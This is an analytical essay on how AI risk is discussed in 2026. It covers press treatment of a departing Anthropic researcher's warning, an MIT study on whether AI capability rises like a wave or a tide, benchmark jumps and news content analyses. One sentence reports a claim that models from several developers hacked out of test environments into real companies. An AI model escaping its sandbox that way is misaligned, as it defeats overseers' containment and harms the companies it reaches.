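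Some outlets misreported the statements. Coxon said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade but gave no probability. Hubinger put the probability at more than 10 percent over the next ten years. The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a light column about whether to bother with a pension, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's date to Coxon.

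Leong's headline also called Coxon a safety researcher, although the article mentions his work on pretraining. Readers expect a safety researcher to worry about safety, but Coxon had helped to make the models more capable, so he was warning people about his own work.

### Too much scorn or too little scrutiny

A reader of a single newspaper could have seen almost all of these treatments within a week. On September 17, The Irish Times asked whether AI would kill everyone. It published O'Connell's attack on the hype on the 19th and the pension joke on the 21st. On the 22nd, it ran Linehan's (2026) media column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, whose summary said the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers".

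Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, criticizes the coverage from the other side, arguing that prestigious outlets amplify doomers uncritically. Some of the September coverage supports her, including the BBC interview with Hinton that Ball criticized. "Chilling" is also an odd word for a news report to use about a claim it hasn't examined. But two days after Coxon's post, the same site that had carried Nolan's straightforward account of it published Forlini's demand for evidence. Weiss-Blatt's complaint fits the first day's news and the broadcast interviews better than what followed.

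Her complaint and the worriers' complaint about mockery can both be right, because an editor can print a frightening number and, days later, a joke about it, without ever asking where the number came from.

The size of the reaction is also not evidence of who was right. Lichtenberg explains it partly by anger over data centers and partly by an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. He notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave a simpler explanation in his newsletter Interconnects, writing that "fear sells". The Center for AI Safety, which wants people to worry, offered its own explanation in *AISN #81*, where Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported that attention to AI risk surged after the post and rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

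Reporters are right to look into worried technologists' money, friends and motives. Viewers should know when ControlAI has paid for a video, just as readers should know that the Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, which the article on influencers disclosed. Such facts matter more for some claims than for others. Coxon wrote that executives who sound calm in the press "express fear privately". Outsiders have only his word for that, so his character and finances matter a lot. Marks wrote that models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. Investigators can check that against the companies' records, so his personal ties matter less.

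## Whether AI actually advances like a wave

Readers can test one claim implied by the wave metaphor without knowing anything about the people who use it. Amodei, Georgieva and Suleyman use the metaphor mainly to convey AI's speed and scale, but a wave also arrives all at once, hitting people who were on dry sand a moment before. If AI advances that way, a worker could watch it fail at her job for years and then lose the job within months.

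In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and seven colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) tested whether AI advances like a wave. In a crashing wave, AI's abilities jump on a small set of tasks and stay the same on the rest. In a rising tide, they improve steadily, and possibly quickly, on nearly all tasks at once. The first version of the paper, released at the start of April, covered over 3,000 tasks and more than 17,000 evaluations by workers. The July version expanded this to 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations. In both versions, the researchers found little evidence of crashing waves and a great deal of evidence of rising tides.

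### Steep curves and flat ones

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in each occupation. The researchers used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might save at least 10 percent of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of each task that included all the information needed to do it. The researchers gave these to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each example would take a person and graded the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient and a manager would accept it without edits. The researchers counted scores of 7 or higher as successes.

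Whether AI advances like a wave or a tide depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In a wave, models might nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person ten minutes, nearly always fail at those that take a day, and be unreliable only in a narrow band between. Each improvement moves that band toward longer tasks, and people who do those tasks see AI go from useless to competent in a short time. In a tide, models do almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, and each improvement raises success rates a little on all of them.

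Mertens and colleagues measured this with a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped formula for probabilities:

log-odds of success = a + b × log₁₀(task length)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The slope, b, is close to zero for a tide and strongly negative for a wave. It was −0.27 in the July data and −1.08 for results from METR, a group that tests AI on software and research tasks.

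If both curves passed 50 percent at a 49-minute task, success on the MIT slope would fall from 61 percent on a one-minute task to 39 percent on a 40-hour task. On METR's slope, it would fall from 86 percent to 14 percent. The name "crashing wave" for METR's pattern comes from the MIT team, not METR. METR's best-known result is itself a smooth trend, in which the length of task that models complete half the time has doubled every six or seven months.

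For the leading models of each period, the researchers added a term for release date. With task length in minutes and dates in years since the start of 2023, their estimate comes to:

log-odds = 0.44 + 0.41 × years − 0.31 × log₁₀(minutes)

For a 90-minute task, the formula gives a success rate of about 60 percent in mid-2024 and 71 percent in August 2025, matching the paper's main finding. The odds of success multiply by about one and a half each year for tasks of any length, so the success rate rises fastest around 50 percent and slows as it nears 100. If that pace continues, the rate for a 90-minute task would reach 91 percent at the start of 2029, 94 percent a year later and 99 percent only in 2034. The paper's April version projected 80 to 95 percent on most text-based tasks by 2029, and the July version projected 88 to 97 percent by 2030.

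These projections cover only work that a model can do in text, judged by a low standard of quality. In the April version, the leading models of mid-2024 succeeded half the time on three-hour tasks when the answer had to be minimally sufficient, but when it had to be of average quality, they succeeded that often only on nine-minute tasks.

### Is the curve really that flat?

Workers' guesses about how long a task takes are rough, and random errors in them would make a steep curve look flat. The researchers simulated this and found that the typical guess would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to flatten METR's slope to theirs, an error they consider implausibly large.

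The simulation doesn't account for errors that all lean the same way. The blog post *Rising Tides* suggests that graders may have become tired or lenient on the longer tasks. It adds that they were recruited through Prolific, a platform that advertises to AI developers, so many probably guessed what they were grading. A bigger problem is that answers were limited to 700 words, even for tasks that supposedly take a week. A good answer of that length may only outline the work, which would make long tasks look easier than they are.

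An average can also hide sudden changes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 averaged about 50 percent on tasks near the limit of its ability, but it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a new model turns a few of those failures into successes in every occupation, the averages rise smoothly even though performance on those particular tasks changes suddenly.

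METR tests mostly software work, but that alone doesn't explain why its results differ from MIT's, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs in the MIT data was only −0.25. Mertens and colleagues think the results may differ because METR's tasks have definite right answers. When AI writes a program, it either runs or crashes, while the memos AI writes can get slightly better every year. If they are right, AI could advance like a wave in the parts of a programmer's job that a computer can check and like a tide in the rest.

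METR's evidence also has gaps. According to a METR (2026) update, only 31 of the 228 tasks in its test suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. A METR researcher (METR, 2026) noted that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, about 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. Neither group can say much yet about projects that last for months.

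### The same average, different people

Suppose there are ten groups of tasks, each the work of 1,000 people, and AI succeeds at 15 percent of the work in every group. Employers hand a group's work to AI once it succeeds 80 percent of the time. In one scenario, AI's success rate rises by 80 percentage points in a single group each year, and in the other, it rises by 8 points a year in all ten.

| | One group rises 80 points a year | All ten rise 8 points a year |
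|---|---|---|
| Average gain each year | 8 points | 8 points |
| Groups past 80 percent after one year | 1 | 0 |
| After eight years | 8 | 0 |
| After nine years | 9 | 10 |

The wave replaces 1,000 people in the first year, and the other 9,000 could help support them or make room for them in other jobs. It spreads the replacement of all 10,000 over a decade. The tide replaces nobody for eight years while it brings all ten groups to 79 percent, then carries all 10,000 people past the threshold together in the ninth.

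Real employers have different thresholds. METR's researcher notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, and such differences would spread out the job losses. Still, steady progress in what AI can do doesn't guarantee a steady effect on jobs. A tide also leaves displaced workers with fewer jobs to move to. The subtitle translators O'Connor described could move into neighboring professions, but that helps less if AI is improving at those too.

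People worried about existential risk have another reason not to rely on the average. If AI improved by 80 points at designing pathogens and didn't improve at anything else, the average across 6,648 tasks would rise by about a hundredth of a point.

### Sudden jumps on hard tests

Scores on some of the hardest tests look much more like waves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the test, launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 percent. That spring GPT-5.5 got 0.43 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In September GPT-6 Astra got 62.7 percent, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called "a noticeable step-function change". By November its successor had reached 70.3 percent on the same standard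 setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported.

Part of the ARC-AGI-3 jump in the headlines came from differences in how the models were tested. A model takes the test through a harness, the software that controls what it sees and remembers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a much better result from the same model after OpenAI changed how it kept its reasoning and older context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised a score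 of 99.9 percent for Astra, which used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models.

The rise from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 99.9 percent therefore reflects both a better model and a better setup. But The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because the score still rose by 55 points between Sol and Astra on the official harness alone.

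Jumps like this can come from gradual improvement. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves the puzzle 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Mertens and colleagues suggest the same explanation for steep slopes, which would appear where longer tasks have more steps that all have to go right. ARC Prize saw something similar in the games, where a model that grasped the rules generally played about as efficiently as a person.

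Test makers also look for problems at the edge of what AI can do. METR's researcher says the group mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Scores on such a test start near zero and, if the guess is right, rise quickly. On most of the MIT tasks, by contrast, models already succeeded 40 to 70 percent of the time. In Moravec's picture of a flood rising over a landscape, the water can climb at a constant rate and still reach each village on a particular day. A hard benchmark shows when the water reaches one village, while the MIT study averages over thousands.

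The two kinds of evidence also cover different periods. The newest model in the MIT study dates from August 2025, before any of the jumps described here, so the study can't show whether the progress it measured sped up in 2026. The researchers call their projection an upper bound because they expect limits on computing power and research progress to slow AI down. The trend line can't confirm that forecast, which is about the causes of progress.

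### Capability, adoption and jobs

The MIT graders judged whether an answer was good enough. Before a model's good answers can lead to job losses, a company has to give the model the right information, connect it to its own systems, check the results and accept liability for mistakes. Mertens and colleagues call these "last-mile" costs and expect them to hold back small firms in particular. *AI angst mutates into ‘FOBO’ as Fear of Becoming Obsolete takes over* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a March 2026 Goldman Sachs estimate that fewer than 19 percent of American business establishments had adopted AI, with 22.3 percent expected six months later.

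Adoption is uneven inside companies too. Joe Depa, the chief innovation officer of the consulting firm EY, told Lichtenberg that junior staff had taken up AI quickly and senior staff less so. He said some excellent software developers had refused to use it and had fallen from the top of their peer group to the bottom as colleagues who used it overtook them, though AI had not replaced anyone.

When AI takes over the routine part of a job, the remaining work may be more skilled and better paid. If it takes over the skilled part, more people can do the remaining work, and pay may fall. Employment can also rise or fall, so a task success rate of 90 percent doesn't mean that 90 percent of jobs will disappear. IBTimes UK's *MIT Report Finds That AI Isn't Killing Jobs, It's Reorganizing Them*, which covered a separate report from MIT Technology Review, described an American job market that was stable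 overall but in which young people in entry-level jobs were feeling the effects first.

Slow adoption offers some protection, but it could end abruptly. If models become much more capable while most firms hardly use them, a cheap product that makes them easy to install could bring several years of progress into offices at once.

### How a fast tide became good news

The April abstract describes AI performance as "high and improving rapidly across a wide range of tasks" and adds that adoption could take substantially longer. Many reports included the point about adoption but left out the one about performance.

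Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) opened by saying that AI would change people's jobs but was "not going to replace them en masse", and attributed this to the research. The researchers hadn't measured employment, and they wrote of "potentially substantial labor-market impacts". Axios reported the main figures accurately, including the rise from 50 to 65 percent and the projection for 2029. It also noted that employers had cited AI in 10 percent of February's job cuts, though some may have been using it as an excuse.

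ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) asked whether readers were worried about their jobs and offered them "a slower shift". Its next paragraph quoted the researchers on substantial impacts. Startup Fortune's *MIT Research* (2026), which drew on ZDNET, opened with "The panic selling of career plans can probably stop."

Lichtenberg's account in Fortune was the most careful of these. He called the flood slow but also "serious and accelerating", and quoted the researchers' warning that "gradualism is not inherently protective". He concluded that workers' fear "isn’t irrational, it’s premature". His one clear error overstated how fast AI is improving. He gave yearly gains of 15 to 16 percentage points, but the paper estimates 8 to 11.

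The reassuring versions confuse gradual with slow. The study found that progress was gradual, meaning that success on a type of task passes through intermediate rates instead of jumping from failure to success. But in the April version, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, toward the fast end of METR's estimates. That figure exaggerates the speed, because the success rate varies so little with task length that a doubling in length corresponds to only about two percentage points. Even so, a rise in the success rate from 60 percent to above 70 in little more than a year is quick by any ordinary standard.

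The way the research was presented contributed to reporters' mistake. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the two bodies that set up the research group, wrote of a "slowly rising tide". Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, quotes Mertens as saying, "The key point is that this gives us time." Mertens also compared the two patterns to standing on a beach, where a crashing wave knocks over a few people but a tide rises around everyone. The comparison fits his results, but whether it is reassuring depends on how far AI automation goes and whether people can avoid its effects.

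### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could give the same tasks to every new model for several years, starting with those released since August 2025, and track each task separately instead of averaging the results. If models went from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at most tasks within one or two releases, AI would be advancing in waves on individual work tasks, even if the average rose smoothly. The tasks would have to include long projects with a finished product, graded by someone who needs to use it, and researchers would have to report how often the work was good as well as passable.

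Even that would measure only AI's ability, so to learn whether workers experience a wave, economists would need to match these scores with payroll records and the dates when firms began using AI for each kind of work. In a wave, employment in an occupation would hold steady until AI became reliable enough, then drop within a year or two. In a tide, hiring and pay would start to shift well before that point, while people still had time to adjust.

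## Whether news coverage is alarmist or dismissive

In the weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, newspapers repeated his warning, demanded evidence for it and joked about it. A few striking articles from one month can't show which of these treatments is usual, but content analyses of larger samples might.

People on all sides of the AI debate think the press favors someone else. Those who worry about existential risk complain that reporters treat them as cranks. In Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, described two other complaints. Many technologists say in private that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots", and Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that it dwells on extinction at the expense of present harms. Nielsen thought the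 research suggested instead that reporters follow the industry's lead and believe too much of what companies say.

A single measure can't test all of these complaints. A story about a chatbot that fails at simple sums, one about a fraud committed with a cloned voice, and one about the possible extinction of humanity are all negative about AI. But only the last could be called alarmist about advanced AI, and the first would reassure anyone who feared a superintelligence. Most content analyses measure whether a story makes AI look good or bad, so they provide only indirect evidence about alarm and dismissal.

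### From business news to warnings

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analyzed 399 articles that five American newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. Business was the most common main topic. About 65 percent of the articles cited someone from a company, and 29 percent cited a scientist. Benefits appeared in 53 percent and risks in 48 percent. The articles discussed job losses and privacy fairly specifically but were vague about threats to human existence.

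British coverage was similar. In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and his colleagues at the Reuters Institute found that nearly 60 percent of British articles on AI centered on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT. Their coders looked for "hype rhetoric", meaning grandiose expectations, and "disappointment rhetoric", meaning complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Most articles contained neither, but disappointment was more common than hype. Ninety percent were mainly about the present. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned massive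 job losses.

Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. But nearly half the articles came from the Journal, which was by far the most favorable of the three newspapers. With the newspapers weighted equally, the figures would be about 42 and 40 percent.

Coverage varied more with the choice of sources. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people invested in the AI product described, compared with 12 percent of articles that quoted no such person. Some of that gap must come from the choice of story, since a reporter covering a product launch calls different people from one investigating a scandal. Still, the gap supports Nielsen's complaint better than any overall count of good and bad news does.

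*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. Software labeled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk.

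After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles with some language of danger rose modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, while the number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. (This is a little over a sixfold increase, not tenfold as stated in the abstract.) The sample therefore had about 50 articles a month with language of danger before the release and about 377 after it. People who felt that the press was suddenly publishing many more warnings were right, but the main reason was that it was publishing many more articles about AI.

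Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 sentences that contained language of danger, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. The researchers call the new narrative "much more alarmist", which seems too strong. Much of the increase came from stories about particular abuses, such as fraud and cheating, and a warning that chatbots help criminals write convincing emails is accurate. Vague threats fit the description better, and their share of the sentences roughly doubled, to about 30 percent.

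*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that stories related to AI risk rose from 0.31 percent of Wall Street Journal articles in 2016 to 7.70 percent, or about one in 13, in 2025. The figures don't show whether the Journal took the risks seriously or mocked them.

### Is North America unusually gloomy?

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared AI news in North America, China, India and the Middle East, using articles from 12 English-language outlets published between January 2022 and September 9, 2024. The North American outlets were Canada's Globe and Mail and the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied. The abstract gives the sample as 12,924 articles about AI, but the methods section shows that only 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000, 1,000 from each region, were comparison articles that the same search had found but that were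 not mainly about AI.

Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to analyze every article. Each model produced a one-sentence moral of the story, a few keywords summarizing that moral, and a rating of the tone as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then sorted some of the most common keywords into "caution", which includes risk, safety, privacy and accountability, and "innovation", which includes progress, efficiency and growth. People who checked a sample rated 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant.

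| Share of stories judged negative | North America | Other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI | 33.1% | 12.8 to 14.7% |
| Comparison stories | 40.8% | 14.9 to 24.5% |

North American stories about AI were more than twice as likely to be negative as those elsewhere, but only a third were negative. Piper and Pearman's statistical model implies that about 42 percent were neutral and 25 percent positive. In each of the other regions, more than half were positive. On these figures, North American newspapers also covered AI more favorably than other subjects.

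North American stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, in effect comparing stories with the same tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they left out. They conclude that the caution comes largely from general negativity in North American news, and little of it from a special concern about AI.

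This goes further than their evidence. The sentiment question in their appendix is about how the story portrays AI. A story that warns readers about AI will usually portray it badly, so adjusting for that portrayal removes much of the caution they were trying to explain. The gap would have shrunk even if North American reporters were unusually worried about AI and cheerful about everything else. The question also makes little sense for the comparison stories, which mention AI only in passing or, as with some articles about Air India, not at all. If the models answered it literally, the 40.8 percent doesn't measure how gloomy North American news is in general. Asking about the mood of each story as a whole would be a fairer test.

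North American coverage may look negative partly because some of the other outlets are unusually positive about AI. *China Daily*, which supplied 700 of the AI articles, is a state newspaper in a country whose government promotes AI.

Cautionary coverage also isn't necessarily alarmist. "Trust" and "transparency" count as cautionary keywords, so a story about a hospital earning its patients' trust could qualify. "Skepticism" doesn't count, although it was among the keywords most typical of North America, along with "greed" and "exploitation". Greed and exploitation are faults of companies, but skepticism could be doubt about either AI's promises or its dangers, so some of the gloomy North American coverage may be dismissive.

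### Which dangers make the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which AI harms the press reports. They gathered 31,252 articles published in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024, mostly from sites without a paywall. Using GPT-4o, they identified 12,385 articles, about 40 percent, that reported at least one harm from AI, and sorted the harms into seven categories from a list compiled by MIT researchers. The two most common categories were socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as inequality, and malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. An article could count in both.

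| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

Stories about AI escaping human control fall into a smaller category that covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This category appeared in 20.0 percent of American articles and 21.4 percent of Israeli ones, the highest shares among the six countries. Since it also includes chatbots with weak safeguards and systems that work poorly, the share of articles about losing control or extinction was presumably much lower. That counts against the idea that killer robots dominate the news, at least up to October 2024.

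Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by their politics, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check. Outlets on the right reported malicious use in 43.1 percent of their articles, against 36.2 percent on the left. They reported socioeconomic and environmental harms less often, in 25.7 percent against 36.7 percent. Surprisingly, they reported discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36.1 percent against 24.9 percent. The examples explain this, because the category combines opposite grievances. Outlets on the right complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of color, while outlets on the left wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

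Right-leaning outlets focused their AI safety coverage on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning outlets focused on weak safeguards. This is surprising because people around President Trump later used "doomer" as an insult, after right-leaning outlets had been passing on the doomers' message. But Allaham and colleagues support the contrast with examples rather than a count, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from outlets on the right.

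### Why the findings seem to conflict

Most evidence that AI news is cheerful business coverage predates ChatGPT, while the evidence that it is a stream of warnings is mostly more recent. Vicsek and colleagues chose a year when the newspapers had lost some interest in AI. Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles only through May 31, 2023, just as the Statement on AI Risk put extinction on front pages, so the statement can't explain most of the rise in language about danger.

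Part of the apparent change may come from differences in how researchers measured coverage. In 2021 and 2022 benefits outweighed costs in the three American newspapers, while in the later North American sample negative stories outnumbered positive ones. But Vicsek and colleagues had people code the benefits and costs in each article, and Piper and Pearman had language models judge how it portrayed AI. An article that reports a new cancer test but spends several paragraphs on its errors could be rated differently under the two methods.

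Headlines give a different picture. Roe and Perkins (2023) studied 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023, without the articles beneath them. Nieman Lab quotes early research that found British headlines about generative AI "oscillating" between hopes of solving society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. A balanced article can carry a frightening headline, as several reports of Georgieva's tsunami speech did, and many readers see only the headline. Researchers who code headlines may therefore find the press alarmist while those who code whole articles find it cautious, and both would be right.

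Coverage also varies by country and type of outlet, so a general claim about "the media" often describes only the newspapers the speaker reads. Before ChatGPT's release, the Washington Post stressed the drawbacks in half its AI articles, and the Wall Street Journal did so in about a quarter.

### Inevitability and the wave metaphor

News coverage can treat AI's impact as inevitable, as the wave metaphor does, without using the metaphor. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes their finding as "open-ended technological inevitability". The newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, with governments, companies,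 experts and citizens struggling over it. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

Magalhães argues that journalists have served the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. This argument is close to O'Connor's objection to the wave metaphor, and it suggests that banning the word "tsunami" from headlines wouldn't answer that objection. But unlike the metaphor, these newspapers showed people fighting over what AI would do, and mainly left out the possibility of refusing AI.

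The wave metaphor may be rarer than its prominence suggests. For *Conceptual Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence and AI Development in The Guardian Newspaper*, Nguyen (2024) read 33 Guardian articles from 2022 to January 2024 and found 103 metaphors for AI. Ninety-one compared it to a human being, nine to an animal and three to a natural force. Of those three, one was a whirlwind and another was a "rising tide", in a sentence denying that the tide would dissolve what makes people human. Only the third, "the tidal wave unleashed by generative AI", was the metaphor O'Connor complains about.

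These numbers are too small to show much. Three expressions can come from at most three of the 33 articles, or 9 percent. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could then be anywhere from about 2 to 24 percent, and it wasn't random, because Nguyen picked the articles through Google searches and the links beneath each story. The total of 91 also includes phrases such as "AI can help with tasks", which few readers would notice as metaphors, so waves made up a larger share of the vivid ones. Nguyen separately counted 38 metaphors for the development of AI, and 35 of them described it as a race or a war. On this evidence, Guardian readers saw AI described as a contest between companies, which the companies could in principle stop, far more often than as a force of nature.

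Other researchers have collected wave metaphors without counting how often they occur. In *Cognitive model “AI IS A DANGER”*, Shekhovtseva, Kamyshanchenko and Strakhova (2025) found texts from The Guardian and Inside Higher Ed that described an "AI tsunami" and a chatbot washing over the world "in wave after wave". Nerlich (2024) noted that some people fear a tsunami crashing into the labor market while others want to ride it.

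### Counting waves and doomers

None of these studies measures dismissal directly, but Vicsek and colleagues remark that the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared in their 208 articles, and that the articles using them tended to criticize them as unrealistic and as a source of hype. This fits the complaint that the press dismissed the subject, but the remark rests on very few articles, all from before the subject became major news.

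Larger and newer studies measured other things. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals. They identify three main debates about AI, one of which includes whether to slow it down or speed it up. That finding does not show how reporters treat each side. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) found six narratives in English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024. One is "AI versus human", but none is about mocking people who worry.

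None of these studies counts how often reporters call someone a doomer, attribute a warning to salesmanship or compare worried people to a cult. Only the Wall Street Journal figures reach 2025, and none of the samples includes articles from 2026. So neither side has a count to support its complaint about the coverage of Coxon, the mathematicians' letter or the super PACs.

A study to fill the gap would start with a random sample of AI articles from 2022 to the end of 2026, including those from tabloids, broadcasters and paywalled newspapers. A keyword search wouldn't be enough, because water words can describe something other than AI itself. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025) notes that words such as "deluge" and "flood" now surround "AI slop", meaning poor-quality AI-generated material. A "wave of layoffs" isn't a metaphor for AI either. For each use of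 such a word, coders would record what it describes, whether it appears in the headline, and whether the reporter is quoting someone like Georgieva.

The sample would also have to be large. If 2 percent of articles used the metaphor, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 40 of them, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Language models could do much of the reading, but because the metaphor would be rare, even a low error rate could produce as many false positives as correct matches. A model that found all 40 and wrongly flagged just 2 percent of the other 1,960 would produce 39 false positives, about half of all the articles it flagged. People would have to check every flagged article and a sample of the rest.

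To measure dismissal, researchers would have to look only at articles that mention existential risk. Otherwise, thousands of stories about chip sales and school essays would make both alarm and dismissal look rare. Coders should record separately whether an article repeats a warning, whether it examines the argument for the warning, and what it says about the motives, beliefs or character of the people who gave it. An article could then count as alarmist, dismissive, both or neither. The study would also show how often reporters print figures such as Hubinger's without asking what they are based on.

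## Whether metaphors and wording change opinion

Nobody seems to have tested whether the word "tsunami" changes readers' minds about AI. Searches of PubMed, arXiv and the open web found no experiment that gives people the same facts about AI with "wave", "tsunami" or "flood" in one version and plain language in another. The searches may have missed one, but claims that the metaphor makes readers fatalistic, or more alert, probably rest on intuition or on research about other subjects.

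*Reasoning COVID-19* argues from intuition that words such as "tsunami" and "wave" make a pandemic look like a force beyond human control, so the public may stop asking which people and institutions are responsible. O'Connor objects to the "wave" metaphor for AI for much the same reason. Both could be right, but neither tested the idea on readers.

### Floods of immigrants

The closest test of a water metaphor is *Walls Block Waves* (Jimenez, Arndt and Landau, 2021), which studied whether describing immigrants as a flood makes Americans more likely to support a wall along the Mexican border. The researchers began with 4,067 Twitter posts that carried one of three hashtags. Water words described immigrants in only about 26 of the posts tagged #BuildTheWall (1.91 percent), about 8 of those tagged #DeportThemAll (0.60 percent) and none of those tagged #NoWall. People who wanted a wall used the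 metaphor more often, but they may have chosen it because they already wanted a wall.

In early 2019 Jimenez and colleagues ran the same experiment twice, with 737 people in total after excluding anyone who failed an attention check. Everyone read an opinion piece that blamed illegal immigrants for a weak economy. In one version immigrants "come into our nation", and in the other they "flood into our nation". Readers then rated their support for a wall from 1 to 7.

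The two groups' average support did not differ reliably (p = .57, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 57 percent of the time). After Jimenez and colleagues adjusted for how conservative people were and how strongly they supported Donald Trump, support for the wall averaged 3.22 in the flood group and 3.01 in the other (p = .01), a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the effect is real, a randomly chosen reader of the flood version would support the wall more strongly than a randomly chosen reader of the plain version about 53 percent of the time.

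There was good reason to adjust for participants' politics, because the plain-language group in the second run happened to include stronger Trump supporters. They would have wanted a wall whatever they read, which could have hidden an effect. But participants answered the questions about politics after reading the article. If the flood language annoyed some of them into reporting less support for Trump, the adjustment could have created an effect that wasn't there.

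The flood article also said that a border wall would "act as a levee against the incoming floodwaters", so readers didn't have to infer from the metaphor that a barrier was needed. The experiment therefore tests an extended comparison that recommends a policy, which goes well beyond Georgieva's one-line remark about a tsunami.

In a pilot study with 302 other people, the flood version did not make illegal immigration seem a bigger problem, worsen feelings about immigrants or raise guesses about how many cross the border each day. If the later effect on support for the wall is real, the metaphor changed which remedy people liked without making them more alarmed. O'Connor's objection to the AI wave also supposes that a metaphor can change which response people favor, but she expects the wave to make people prepare for AI and neglect the chance to control it. The flood metaphor, if it did anything,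 made people want to keep immigrants out. People can dam a flood but can do little to stop a tsunami, so "a flood of AI" and "an AI tsunami" might push readers toward different policies.

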